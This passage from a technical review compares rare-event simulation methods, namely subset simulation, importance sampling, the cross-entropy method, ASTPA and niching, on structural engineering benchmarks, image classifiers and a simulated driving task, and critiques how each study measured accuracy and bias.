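Arief and colleagues extend the approach to systems whose inner workings are unknown. Their method, Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE), trains a ReLU network to classify inputs as failing or not, then searches that network for dominating points. The training samples can come from any method, including splitting and the cross-entropy method. Because the trained network misclassifies some inputs, Deep-PrAE estimates an upper bound on p rather than p.

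The bound relies on a property that Arief and colleagues call orthogonal monotonicity: if an input fails, every input at least as extreme in all coordinates also fails. In a driving test, for example, this might mean that if the car crashes when another car cuts in at a certain speed and distance, it also crashes when that car is faster and closer. A safe sample then proves that the whole box between it and the origin is safe, so only inputs outside all of these boxes can fail. Deep-PrAE sets the network's threshold low enough to label all of those inputs as possible failures, then estimates the probability of the labeled set by importance sampling. If the network is poor, the bound is too high but still valid.

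The boxes cover very little in high dimension. If two inputs are drawn at random, the chance that the first is farther from the origin than the second in every coordinate is 2⁻ᵈ. With 10,000 safe samples, a typical safe input lies in about 10 boxes at d = 10, but has about a 1% chance of lying in any box at d = 20. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) confirms that the bound becomes too conservative very quickly as d grows. Collecting new training samples near the dominating points and repeating the process makes the bound much tighter.

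The same work introduces Deep Importance Sampling (Deep IS), which gives up the bound. It uses the learned failure region unchanged, finds the dominating points and runs the real system on draws from the mixture. One experiment tests an autonomous car's controller when another car cuts in front of it while a third follows behind. The other tests a traffic-sign classifier with noisy images. Deep IS needed as little as 1/43 of the samples that plain sampling takes for a 10% error, and less than 1/600 on the classifier, where failures were very rare.

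These savings depend on the training data. Deep IS assumes the user already has examples of failure. If the training data include none from one of the failure regions, the proposal may produce no draws there, and the estimate would then be too low with no warning, as in the two-region example. Deep-PrAE avoids this risk as long as failure is monotone.

Bernard and colleagues get guaranteed bounds from a different assumption, a known limit L on how fast the score can change. They divide the input space into cubes and run the system once at the center of each. If the score there is far enough above zero, every input in the cube must fail, and if it is far enough below, every input must be safe. The method keeps subdividing the undecided cubes. After n calls, the gap between the upper and lower bounds is at most a constant times n^(−1/(d−1)). Halving the gap takes twice as many calls with two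 inputs and 512 times as many with ten. They proved that no method can improve on this rate under their assumptions, so knowing L is not enough to make guaranteed bounds practical in high dimension.

### Recent proposals and their assumptions

For their quadratic proposals, Wang, Katsevich and Tong assume that a single most probable failure point dominates. Near that point, the failure boundary must be smooth, with failures on only one side, and must not bend around the origin as tightly as the sphere that touches it there. In four tests, including a portfolio loss and a diffusion problem, the relative variance was substantially lower than with Gaussian proposals, in some cases by several orders of magnitude.

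Their error bound covers high-dimensional problems, but its main term is proportional to d/b times the size of the boundary's third derivatives in rescaled units, where d is the number of inputs and b is the distance to the failure point. For d = 784 and b = 4.753, d/b is 165, so the bound is small only if the boundary is very close to quadratic.

The draws below the quadratic protect against errors near the failure point but not against missing a separate region. In the two-region example, with half of the draws below the quadratic, each draw would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ of reaching the farther region. The method would again return the wrong answer of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and the better proposal would only make it look more precise, with an apparent error of 3% for 1,000 draws.

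The cross-entropy method can fit a Gaussian that is too narrow, which can make the variance of the estimate infinite. To prevent this, Lorek and colleagues require every component of a Gaussian mixture to have more than half the variance of the true distribution in every direction. They proved that, for Gaussian inputs, this keeps the variance finite whatever the shape of the failure region. Their method first moves the mixture toward failure without using weights, then refines it with a weighted fit.

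Without the constraint, the first stage returned zero or an unusable number in at least 19 of 20 runs on five of the seven test problems. Adding the constraint eliminated these failures. On a two-input problem with two failure regions and p = 4.8 × 10⁻⁶, a constrained mixture had a coefficient of variation of 1.8%, compared with 7.5% for a defensive mixture that took a tenth of its draws from the true distribution.

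One of their examples is close to the two-region problem. A single standard Gaussian input fails when it is above 4 or below −4, so the failure probability is p = 6.33 × 10⁻⁵. The constrained mixture found both sides and had a coefficient of variation of 0.5% after refinement. Subset simulation and adaptive multilevel splitting also averaged 6.33 × 10⁻⁵, with typical errors of about 6% and 10% respectively. However, the same table lists a coefficient of variation above 50% for each of these two methods, which is hard to reconcile with those errors.

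Finite variance does not guarantee coverage, however. A standard Gaussian centered at 4u meets the constraint, but in the two-region example the estimator's variance, though finite, is about 80 billion times that of plain sampling. Lorek and colleagues acknowledge that their mixtures can miss failure regions and that a finite variance may still be too large to be practical. Their first stage makes the mixture more likely to cover every region, but unlike the search by Bai and colleagues, it cannot prove that none is missing.

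## What do engineering benchmarks show?

Engineers have compared splitting and importance sampling on shared problems since the 2000s. Subset simulation, a splitting method, has been dependable when there is one broad failure region, although importance sampling with a well-fitted proposal often needs fewer model evaluations. Both standard approaches can do badly when failures lie in narrow or separate regions, and several recent methods combine parts of the two.

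### The 2007 exercise

In 2004, the Institute of Engineering Mechanics at the University of Innsbruck proposed a common test for new methods. *Benchmark Study on Reliability Estimation in Higher Dimensions of Structural Systems* (2005) describes the test's three problems. They have many random inputs and cover linear and nonlinear structures with uncertain materials, uncertain loads or both. Research groups published their results in 2007.

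In *Application of subset simulation methods to reliability benchmark problems*, Au, Ching and Beck (2007) applied three variants of subset simulation to three benchmark problems. The original variant uses Markov chain moves and worked on all three problems. The second redraws only the later part of each load, so it can't handle structures with uncertain properties. The third combines both kinds of move and can handle such structures. They found all three variants effective in high dimensions and gained some efficiency by using knowledge of the system.

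Katafygiotis and Cheung (2007), in *Application of spherical subset simulation method and auxiliary domain method*, tested two relatives of subset simulation on the benchmark and reported that both were efficient. One divides the failure region into parts, estimates the probability of each as a product of factors, and adds the results. The other uses a preliminary run to build an approximate failure region out of half-spaces, then starts its levels from samples drawn directly in that region. These results show that splitting can handle large structural problems, but each group was testing its own methods.

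*A benchmark study on intelligent sampling techniques in Monte Carlo simulation* (2014) later compared plain sampling, importance sampling, subset simulation and two extrapolation methods on six problems. Dos Santos and Beck, two engineers at the University of São Paulo, were not proposing a method of their own. Importance sampling centered on the most probable failure points was extremely efficient for small probabilities, but those points could be difficult to find. This agrees with the half-space calculation, where importance sampling needed far fewer calls once the user knew the point. Subset simulation performed very well on all six problems.

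Different ways of generating the random numbers were also tested. Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each input into equally probable strips and draws one value from each, improved all the methods.

### Sequential importance sampling

Sequential importance sampling, which Iason Papaioannou and others proposed for structures in 2016, takes its population and kernel from subset simulation and its weights from importance sampling. It uses the same smooth threshold as the improved cross-entropy method, Φ(s(x)/τ), and narrows the width τ in stages:

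1. Draw N inputs from the true distribution and run the system on each.
2. Choose the next width τᵢ so that the weights Φ(s(x)/τᵢ) / Φ(s(x)/τᵢ₋₁) have a preset coefficient of variation. In the first stage, the denominator is 1.
3. Record the average weight.
4. Resample the inputs in proportion to their weights, and move them with a kernel that preserves the new distribution.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the smooth threshold is close to the true one. Then average I(x)/Φ(s(x)/τ), where I(x) is 1 for a failing input and 0 otherwise, and multiply this by all the recorded averages.

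This method becomes subset simulation when a hard threshold replaces the smooth one, as Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026) explain in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*. Unlike the cross-entropy method, subset simulation does not have to fit a proposal at each stage.

The smooth weights appear to be an advantage. In the half-space example with p = 10⁻⁶, a first width of 2 gives an average weight of 0.017, so one stage reduces the product of average weights by nearly as much as two subset simulation levels. The weights have a coefficient of variation of 1.4, compared with 3 for a subset simulation level, where a tenth of the samples have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0.

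In practice, subset simulation has usually done better than sequential importance sampling. *Gradient-Free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (Eshra and Papakonstantinou, 2025) compares the two on 12 cases, with 500 runs of each method per case. Subset simulation had the lower coefficient of variation in 11 of them. One likely reason is that sequential importance sampling chooses the starting points of its chains at random, which adds noise, while subset simulation starts a chain from every survivor.

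### A smooth target and a correction

Eshra and Papakonstantinou were testing a method of their own, the approximate sampling target with post-processing adjustment, or ASTPA. It replaces the sequence of distributions with a single one, proportional to

h(x) = ℓ(x) · f(x)

where f is the true density and ℓ is a smooth function of the score that rises from near 0 for safe inputs to near 1 for inputs well inside the failure region. With the recommended settings, ℓ is 0.1 on the failure boundary. If C is the integral of h, then

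p = C · (average of I(x)/ℓ(x) over samples from h)

The method estimates the two factors separately:

1. Draw a few hundred inputs from a Gaussian with variance 4 and raise the level as in subset simulation. The kernel favors inputs with low density, so the samples move outward quickly. Stop when enough of them fail.
2. Start 5 to 25 Markov chains from these failing inputs. Propose x′ = ax + √(1 − a²) z, accept it with probability min(1, ℓ(x′)/ℓ(x)), and average I(x)/ℓ(x) over the chains.
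3. Fit a Gaussian mixture Q to the chain samples, draw new inputs from it, and average h(x)/Q(x) to estimate C.
4. Multiply the two averages.

The search in step 1 can be quick because its samples don't need to follow the true distribution. In one problem with 102 inputs, the search took 540 of the 7,540 calls, the chains took 5,000, and the correction in step 3 took 2,000.

ASTPA's correction step uses importance sampling over all d inputs, so a few samples can end up with most of the weight. If the chain samples are as informative as n independent samples, errors in the means and variances of one fitted Gaussian multiply the mean squared weight by about e^(2d/n). For n = 500, this factor is about 1.5 with 100 inputs and 23 with 784. The tests use at most 200 inputs, so they don't show whether ASTPA would work on images.

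Eshra and Papakonstantinou describe the estimator as unbiased, but one safeguard can make the estimate too low. They split the draws in step 3 into halves, and if the two estimates of C differ by more than a factor of three, they use the smaller one. They call this conservative, but a lower failure probability makes the system look safer.

### Searching for separate regions

Niching importance sampling, the method of Kinnear and DiazDelaO, tries to find every important failure region before it fits a proposal. The name comes from evolutionary algorithms, where a niche is the neighborhood of one local optimum. The steps are:

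1. Start from a random input and run a Markov chain for ten states. Take the state with the highest score, make its score the new threshold, and continue from there until an input fails or progress stops.
2. Repeat the search from new starting points, rejecting inputs in niches already explored. Two inputs count as being in the same niche if the score at their midpoint is at least as high as the lower of their two scores.
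3. If new starting points keep landing in explored niches, add increasing amounts of noise to them. Stop when this no longer helps or when the search has found about ten failing inputs.
4. Run a Markov chain inside the failure region from each failing input, and fit a direction-and-radius mixture with one component per chain.
5. Use importance weights to correct the share of each component, because chains that cannot cross between regions don't show how probable each region is.
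6. Draw inputs from the mixture, 250 at a time, until the estimated error is 10%. If the weights vary too much, go back to step 4 and extend the chains.

The chains already sample failing inputs, so the first fit needs no weights and avoids the weight collapse that can ruin the learning rounds of the cross-entropy method.

The midpoint test can be misleading in high dimensions. Suppose a system fails when the length of its input vector exceeds a limit. Two independent failing inputs are nearly at right angles, so their midpoint is only about 0.7 times as long and is safe. The test then treats almost every failing input as a separate niche, although there is only one failure region.

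### Results side by side

The table gives the coefficient of variation, with the average number of calls in parentheses. Eshra and Papakonstantinou ran the problems with an ASTPA entry, using the adaptive kernel of Papaioannou and colleagues for subset simulation. Kinnear and DiazDelaO ran the others 100 times each and did not include subset simulation. A bias is marked when the average estimate is more than 10% from the reference value and the scatter among repeated runs does not explain the difference.

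| Problem | d | p | Subset simulation | Sequential importance sampling | Improved cross-entropy | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One main region** | | | | | | |
| Building frame | 102 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 24% (9,200) | 60%, 14% too high (10,100) | 55%, 20% too low (7,600) | ASTPA: 14% (7,500) |
| Building frame | 102 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 35% (12,800) | 132% (12,800) | 85%, 37% too low (11,800) | ASTPA: 27% (7,500) |
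| Steel plate | 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 31% (13,000) | 122% (11,600) | 21% (7,600) | ASTPA: 16% (7,200) |
| Loan portfolio | 102 | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | not run | 22% (8,000) | 6% (8,200) | Niching: 12% (14,300) |
| Loan portfolio | 252 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | not run | 145% (10,400) | 9% (23,300) | Niching: 8% (35,600) |
| **Several regions or strong curvature** | | | | | | |
| Two curved regions | 2 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 72% (5,700) | 118% (5,500) | 18% (3,000) | ASTPA: 16% (2,400) |
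| Himmelblau function | 2 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 53% (7,100) | 30%, 21% too low (6,200) | 37%, 16% too low (6,500) | ASTPA: 18% (3,400) |
| Two narrow strips | 200 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 76% (28,500) | 339% (38,500) | no convergence | ASTPA: 26% (25,400) |
| Two narrower strips | 200 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 207% (38,500) | 289% (45,800) | no convergence | ASTPA: 33% (35,100) |
| Two-mass oscillator | 100 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | not run | 310% (10,000) | 6%, 68% too low (16,300) | Niching: 12%, 11% too low (18,700) |
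| Piecewise-linear score | 100 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | not run | 231% (12,600) | 24%, 99% too low (16,400) | Niching: 10% (9,400) |
| Vehicle suspension | 99 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | not run | zero in every run (16,700) | 382%, 99% too low (9,300) | Niching: 10% (11,700) |

These coefficients of variation are relative to the average estimate, not to the true p, so they can be low even when the bias is large.

### Problems with one main region

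The frame has 34 stories, with a random load on each, and 68 columns of random stiffness. It fails when the top moves sideways by more than a set limit. The displacement is linear in the loads and changes fairly smoothly with the stiffnesses, so the failure region is roughly a half-space.

Subset simulation performed about as theory predicts. The calls correspond to 2,000 samples per level, for which the ideal formula gives an error of 14% at the higher probability and 17% at the lower. The observed errors were 24% and 35%. Their squares are about three and four times the squared ideal errors, close to the factor of 4 for correlated samples. The method's average estimates were within 12% of the reference values in all 12 cases, including those with very large errors.

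On the frame, the improved cross-entropy method was less accurate than subset simulation and clearly biased. On the steel plate, it was more accurate than subset simulation. The plate has a circular hole, its stiffness varies randomly from place to place, and it fails when the stress passes a limit. To match each method's accuracy on the plate, plain sampling would need about 770 times as many calls as subset simulation, about 2,900 times as many as the cross-entropy method, and about 5,200 times as many as ASTPA.

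The portfolio fails when too many borrowers default at once. The borrowers share two sources of risk, and each also has its own random input. The cross-entropy method was the most efficient with 102 inputs and slightly more efficient than niching with 252. Kinnear and DiazDelaO included this problem because it has a single failure region with a complicated shape, which their search often incorrectly identifies as several regions. Niching still gave good estimates but made some unnecessary calls.

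On a smaller version of the portfolio, with 32 inputs and p = 4.3 × 10⁻³, plain sampling would be more accurate than two of the three methods for the same number of calls. Sequential importance sampling had an error of 21% with 7,860 calls, while plain sampling would have 17%. The cross-entropy method had an error of 9% with 58,900 calls, compared with 6% for plain sampling. Only niching was more accurate than plain sampling, with an error of 9% instead of 15% from 10,400 calls.

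With one main failure region, neither family was consistently better. ASTPA did best on the frame and the plate, but nobody ran it on the portfolio. Among the older methods, the cross-entropy method did best when its proposal could fit the failing inputs. Otherwise, subset simulation was more reliable.

### Narrow strips in 200 dimensions

Eshra and Papakonstantinou built their hardest problem from formulas with powers up to the tenth. It has 200 inputs, but the score depends only on the sum of all the inputs and the sum S of the first k, so the failure region has an intrinsic dimension of 2. Failure requires the total to be far from zero in either direction while S stays close to zero. The failure region therefore consists of two narrow strips on opposite sides of the origin.

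In most failing inputs, S is between about −0.7 and 0.7. Its standard deviation under the true distribution is √k, so this range extends 0.22 standard deviations to either side of zero for k = 10 and 0.14 for k = 25. A typical kernel step is 0.3 standard deviations, so it often leaves this range. This explains why the error of subset simulation rose from 76% to 207% although d stayed at 200. At k = 25, subset simulation was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and sequential importance sampling was slightly worse.

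Using a separate step size for each input would not help, because the strips do not line up with the input axes. ASTPA uses a similar move but needs fewer calls, partly because it does not carry a population through many levels. At k = 25, plain sampling would need about 84 times as many calls to match ASTPA.

ASTPA's chains usually cannot cross between the strips, so each strip's share of the samples depends on where the chains started. A wrong share hardly affects the factor that averages I(x)/ℓ(x), because the strips are nearly mirror images and this average is almost the same in both. Two high-dimensional regions of different shapes would be a harder test.

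### Precise answers for the wrong region

The two-mass oscillator moves too far when its random spring stiffnesses fall in either of two separate ranges, one about three times as probable as the other. With 100 inputs, the cross-entropy method's average estimate of the failure probability was 7.9 × 10⁻⁶, about 32% of the true value, with a statistical error of only 6%. The less probable range accounts for about a quarter of the true value, which is close to 32%, so the method probably found only that range in nearly every run.

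The piecewise-linear problem is Breitung's counterexample, in which the score first rises toward the less probable of two failure regions. That region, x₂ ≥ 5, has probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, while the total failure probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. With two inputs, the cross-entropy method averaged 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, close to the true total. With 100 inputs, it averaged 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, so it had missed the region that holds 99% of the failure probability.

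Sequential importance sampling failed less consistently. Its average on this problem was close to the true value, but only because a few runs gave very high estimates. With two inputs and 12,500 calls, its error was 280%, while plain sampling's would have been about 160%.

Niching needed 1,440 calls for a 7% error with two inputs, 9,420 for 10% with 100 inputs and 24,400 for 11% with 300. The number of calls increased because the length of its chains is proportional to the number of inputs, d. The failure region itself hardly became more complex, since Kinnear and DiazDelaO made the larger versions by replacing each original input with a scaled sum of many new ones, which kept the intrinsic dimension at 2.

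For the same reason, these tests cannot show much about how dimension affects splitting kernels. Kinnear and DiazDelaO report that on another example, the meatball function, sequential importance sampling did better with 300 inputs than with two, and they suggest that the added inputs changed how its chains move. But the method's errors were 350% to 520%, so even an average of 100 runs was uncertain by 35% to 52%, and chance could easily account for the improvement.

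Niching's average estimates were below the reference in 13 of 15 cases, usually by less than 10%. The largest gap was 11%, on the oscillator with 100 and 300 inputs, though the reference there is uncertain by about 6%. The stopping rule may cause some of this bias. A run that misses the largest weights gives a low estimate and a small estimated error, so it is more likely to stop early.

### Subset adaptive importance sampling

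*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) combines the rising levels of subset simulation with several Gaussian proposals. In each round, the method draws the same number of inputs from every Gaussian and sets the next level from the best scores. It then assigns each input to the Gaussian most likely to have produced it and refits the Gaussians using the cross-entropy method's weighted averages.

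The method keeps the weights and covariance matrices stable in several ways. It computes each input's weight from the average density of all the Gaussians, so the weight stays moderate if any of them covers that input well. When the weights are too uneven, the method raises them to a power below 1 before fitting. It also adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to each covariance matrix. The final estimate combines all the rounds and gives the later ones more influence.

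The method uses levels, but it has no Markov chain and does not multiply conditional probabilities, so it is a form of importance sampling. Helal and Elvira compared it with two other importance samplers, one that uses subset levels with a single proposal and a cross-entropy method with a population of proposals. They did not run ordinary subset simulation.

The high-dimensional test is a half-space with a failure probability of 2.33 × 10⁻⁴. The version that combines all the rounds had an error of 1.0% with 20 inputs and 5.2% with 80. With 80 inputs, its average estimate was about 8% too high, but the other methods did far worse. The single-proposal method's estimates averaged 5.6 × 10⁻¹², and the population method gave about twice the true value, with an error of 62%.

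Each run made 3,000 draws from each of five proposals in each of seven to nine rounds, for a total of 105,000 to 135,000 calls. With 120,000 calls, plain sampling would have an error of 19%. Subset simulation would have an error of about 6% at any d, according to its formula for correlated samples. It would therefore nearly match the new method at d = 80 and, if the trend continued, be more accurate with more inputs.

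The method is more convincing on two-input problems with several failure regions. In one problem with four regions and p = 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, using 200 draws per proposal, the error was 34% with two proposals, 4% with four and 3% with six. The user needs at least as many proposals as regions, but a few extra did not increase the error.

On another problem, with many scattered failure regions and p = 0.073, the new method had an error of 3.4% after 30,000 calls (30 proposals, 200 draws from each, five rounds). Plain sampling would have an error of 2.0% with the same number of calls, so a rare-event method is unnecessary for failures this common.

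### Tuning and the choice of problems

Two of these papers tested the improved cross-entropy method on the meatball function and reached opposite conclusions. The function has two inputs, a failure probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and several local optima that can lead samples away from the main failure region. Eshra and Papakonstantinou report an average estimate of 1.9 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 600 times too low, using 14,700 calls. Kinnear and DiazDelaO report 1.10 × 10⁻⁵ with an error of 14%, using 31,400 calls and four starting components. The settings must account for most of the difference, and neither result alone is enough to judge the method.

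Kinnear and DiazDelaO tried several numbers of components for the cross-entropy method and reported the best result, while they kept the settings of their own method fixed across all problems. This favors the cross-entropy method, which makes their comparison more credible. Eshra and Papakonstantinou chose the smoothing, the number of chains and their length separately for each problem, and describe these choices as careful but not optimized. Neither paper counts the calls used to choose settings.

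The number of components still mattered with more inputs. On the meatball function with 100 inputs, the cross-entropy method with four components had a coefficient of variation of 995%, about the largest value possible with 100 runs. So one run, whose estimate was about 15 times too high, accounted for nearly all of the average, and the other 99 gave estimates near zero.

Most of the test problems are formulas that a computer can evaluate in a fraction of a second. That speed made it possible to repeat each method hundreds of times and to get reference values from 10⁷ or more plain samples. These formulas are also simpler than many real systems. The half-space has intrinsic dimension 1, the strips have 2, and the enlarged test functions have 2 or 3. The steel plate and the portfolio are better tests of many interacting inputs, but each has only one main region.

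No problem in these papers has both a high intrinsic dimension and several separate failure regions of different shapes. An engineer with such a system and a slow simulator would also have no reference value for choosing the number of components or the length of the chains.

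## What do tests on image classifiers and driving systems show?

On image classifiers, splitting works if its kernel moves the samples far enough, which takes hundreds of random-walk steps or about ten gradient-guided steps. Importance sampling has also given accurate estimates on small images. Direct comparisons are rare. In the clearest one, on a simulated car, splitting's estimates were much closer to the true failure probabilities than those from importance sampling with a proposal trained by the cross-entropy method.

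### Splitting against plain sampling

Webb and colleagues brought splitting to neural networks in 2018. They ruled out the cross-entropy method in advance, arguing that importance sampling scales poorly, and compared splitting only with plain sampling. Their results therefore cannot show whether splitting does better than importance sampling.

Their first test used a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. It came with 500 properties, each a statement about the network's output over some range of inputs. The network is small enough for formal verification to settle all of them. Of the 500, 172 have counterexamples and 328 do not.

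For each property, Webb and colleagues drew inputs uniformly from the allowed range. Plain sampling used 10¹⁰ draws. Splitting used 10,000 samples, kept one tenth of them at each level, and ran 1,000 kernel steps per sample at each level. Both methods estimated a failure probability of zero for all 328 properties without counterexamples. Plain sampling also estimated zero for eight of the other 172, while splitting found a counterexample to every one. If 10¹⁰ draws miss a failure, its probability is probably below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A plain run took about three minutes, and a typical splitting run took about three seconds.

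This test has only six inputs, so it shows how splitting handles rare failures but gives little evidence about high dimensions. Splitting used 10 million calls per level (10,000 samples with 1,000 steps each). By the ideal formula, splitting with these settings is more accurate than plain sampling with the same number of calls only when p is below about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Webb and colleagues also report large speed-ups for common failures, but only because they used the same very large number of samples for every plain run. At p = 10⁻³, plain sampling needs only 10⁵ draws for a 10% error.

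They also tried survival shares of 0.25 and 0.5. These larger shares biased the estimates for the rarer failures, although in the ideal case a larger share reduces the error. Taking more kernel steps helped. The bias probably arose because a larger share means more levels, so the effects of poorly refreshed copies build up. With a share of 0.1, taking 1,000 kernel steps instead of 100 made little difference.

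### More steps for larger images

Webb and colleagues then added uniform noise to images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, which contains small color photographs. The classifiers were networks with two hidden layers of 256 units. On MNIST, 250 kernel steps gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 inputs, about four times as many as MNIST images, and needed more steps for comparable accuracy, so the tests used up to 2,000.

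Random-walk kernel theory predicts this, but the classifier also differed between the two data sets, so the extra steps can't be attributed to dimension alone.

A larger test used a DenseNet, an image classifier with about two million parameters, on the CIFAR-100 data set. Memory limited the population to 300 samples. The estimates agreed with plain sampling, but the plain runs had only 5 million draws. That keeps the relative error within 10% only for probabilities of at least 2 × 10⁻⁵, so there was no reliable value to compare with for much rarer failures.

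Webb and colleagues also used splitting to track how often a classifier failed while it was trained to resist small changes to MNIST images. The training targeted changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Failures under noise of up to 0.2 became rarer, but those under noise of up to 0.3 began to grow more common again after about 20 passes through the training data. Splitting provided this information at both noise levels, where a verification method ran out of memory.

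Some of those estimates reached the preset minimum of e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. No other method could check values that small, and later work gave a reason to doubt them by showing that a kernel that takes too few steps also makes estimates too low.

### Testing against a limit

A manufacturer may only need to know whether p is below some critical level. In 2021, Tit and colleagues turned splitting into a statistical test of this question, with guarantees that hold for any sample size. They report that the test needs few calls to the network, even when the network is large.

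The Poisson distribution from one-at-a-time splitting shows why a test can take much less computation than an estimate. Suppose the critical level is 10⁻⁶ and the population has two samples. In the ideal case, if p is exactly 10⁻⁶, the number of replacements needed to bring both samples into the failure region has mean 2 × 13.8 = 27.6. A tester can stop after 37 replacements and declare p to be below 10⁻⁶ if a sample is still safe. This rule wrongly passes a network with p = 10⁻⁶ about 3.5% of the time, and less often if p is larger. It passes a network with p = 10⁻¹² about 99% of the time.

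With 20 kernel steps per replacement, the test takes about 740 calls, while an estimate with a 10% error takes about 385,000. However, the test can't reliably distinguish 10⁻⁷ from 10⁻⁶. If the kernel hardly moves the copies, the samples also climb too slowly and the run reaches 37 replacements too easily. The network then passes when it should fail, which is more dangerous than failing when it should pass.

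### Gradient kernels on MNIST

Webb and colleagues had suggested that gradients could speed up the kernel, and in 2023 Tit and colleagues tried it. They compared four methods, all of them forms of sequential Monte Carlo:

| Method | Threshold | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues' splitting | Hard | Random walk with uniform steps |
| Random-walk version | Smooth | The Gaussian move that stays on the shell |
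| Langevin version | Smooth | One gradient step per move |
| Hamiltonian version | Smooth | Several gradient steps per move |

On an MNIST classifier with uniform noise of up to 0.15 per pixel, splitting needed at least 500 kernel steps before its average estimate matched the reference, while the Hamiltonian version needed ten moves.

Taking 500 steps removes most of the advantage of splitting. At p = 10⁻⁶, moving the ideal 5,400 samples 500 times at each of five refills takes 13.5 million calls, so plain sampling would need only about seven times as many calls.

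The gradient kernel reduces computation by less than the ratio of 500 to 10, because ten Hamiltonian moves with five gradients each take about 100 calls. The smooth threshold also rises in small stages, which probably outnumber the levels in splitting with a survival share of one tenth.

Tit and colleagues also found a much smaller spread with the Hamiltonian version, but their comparison puts splitting at a disadvantage. In the runs with 200 or more steps, they ran splitting with only 8 or 16 samples. With 16 samples and a survival share of one tenth, only one or two samples survive each level, and every copy comes from those. Estimates from so few samples would scatter widely with any kernel.

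The random-walk version is a fairer comparison because it differs from the gradient versions only in its kernel. With few steps, its estimates were also too low. The Langevin and Hamiltonian versions gave estimates that were too low with one move per stage but close to the reference with five. When Tit and colleagues raised the noise to 0.18, which makes failure more common, the random walk's bias was less visible, but the gradient versions' estimates still varied less for the same number of calls.

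So a short random walk can be unreliable on this classifier even when its kernel stays on the shell. The Langevin kernel, which uses one gradient per move, did slightly better than the Hamiltonian kernel, which uses several. This is odd, because the Langevin kernel is a special case of the Hamiltonian one. Tit and colleagues suspect their automatic choice of path length was far from optimal.

The reference value came from a long run of the Hamiltonian version itself, with 4,096 samples and 200 moves per stage, repeated 200 times. With enough steps and samples, the other methods all approached the same value, which supports using it as the reference even though it came from one of the methods being tested.

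### A zero estimate on ImageNet

The same study then tested two ImageNet classifiers, MobileNetV2 (about 3.4 million parameters) and ResNet18 (about 11 million), on one image each. ImageNet is a collection of full-size photographs, which usually have 150,528 inputs each. Tit and colleagues described both networks as rather lightweight, even in 2023.

On ResNet18, the splitting method of Webb and colleagues returned zero, even with many samples and many kernel steps. On MobileNetV2, its estimates were too low, and one setting with 20 steps and 64 samples also produced zeros. The random-walk version's estimates were clearly too low on MobileNetV2. On ResNet18, its bias was smaller, but its estimates varied more than those of the gradient versions.

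The algorithm stops at its preset minimum if a network has no failing inputs or if the copies stop making progress, so a user could easily misread the zero as evidence that the network has no failing inputs. The gradient methods gave positive estimates for the same image and noise, which is possible only if they found failing inputs, so the true probability was above zero.

How far above is less certain, because there was no reference value for either ImageNet problem and the gradient versions had also underestimated on MNIST when they took too few moves. The results show that random-walk splitting failed on ResNet18, but they are weaker evidence that the gradient estimates are accurate.

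### Proposals from adversarial attacks

*Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) returned to importance sampling for image classifiers. Its method uses adversarial attacks to find where to center the proposal. This search is much easier for a classifier than for most engineering models because attacks on neural networks are already well developed.

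Tit and Furon compared their method with the cross-entropy method and two older engineering methods, FORM and SORM. FORM, the first-order reliability method, finds the distance b to the most probable failure point and estimates the failure probability as Φ(−b), as if the failure boundary were flat. SORM, the second-order method, corrects for the boundary's curvature.

Importance sampling can correct for an attack that stops slightly too far away, while FORM can't. In the half-space example with p = 10⁻⁶, if the attack returns a point in the right direction but 10% too far out, FORM gives 8.6 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 12 times too low. A Gaussian proposal centered on the same point still gives the right answer on average, and getting the estimate's relative error down to 10% takes about 585 draws instead of 540. Sideways errors do more harm. If the point is also off by a length of 2 in directions that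 don't affect failure, the mean squared weight rises by a factor of e⁴, or about 55.

Tit and Furon report accurate estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for a variety of models, which is evidence against the claim that importance sampling never works on images. They also acknowledge that the method depends on how well the attack works and cannot handle data of very high dimension, such as ImageNet.

The second limit probably comes from small sideways errors spread over many pixels, a boundary that curves in many directions, or failure points that the attack never finds. The number of inputs alone doesn't explain it, since a well-centered Gaussian works equally well on a half-space of any dimension. In the thesis *Reliability of Deep Learning with rare event simulation* (2024), Tit also stresses the difficulty of applying traditional reliability methods to the high-dimensional data of deep learning.

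Thales' *Statistical Reliability ML* software (2024) estimates failure probabilities by plain sampling, FORM or importance sampling. For FORM and importance sampling, the user must choose how to find the most probable failure point, and one option is a library of adversarial attacks.

### Traffic rules

Driving simulations add another difficulty, because the random inputs arrive over time. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) tests a simulated car that changes lanes on a highway to avoid a stationary obstacle while two other vehicles move into its path. Each four-second run is divided into 40 steps. The randomness comes from a model of the car's lidar, which sometimes misses a vehicle or reports it in the wrong place.

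Failure means breaking one of four traffic rules, such as keeping a safe distance. Innes and Ramamoorthy wrote each rule as a logical formula over time, which also gives a score for each run. For a rule that must always hold, the score depends on the moment when the car comes closest to breaking it. Splitting starts with 250 runs and discards the 25 safest at each level. It replaces each discarded run by copying a surviving run up to the moment it passed the level and simulating the rest again, as Beck and Zuev do with earthquake loads.

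They compared this with plain sampling and two kinds of importance sampling. One used a fixed proposal that misses half of all vehicles and adds Gaussian noise to the positions of the rest. The other used a neural network proposal trained with the cross-entropy method in ten rounds of 250 runs. The reference values came from 100,000 runs of plain sampling.

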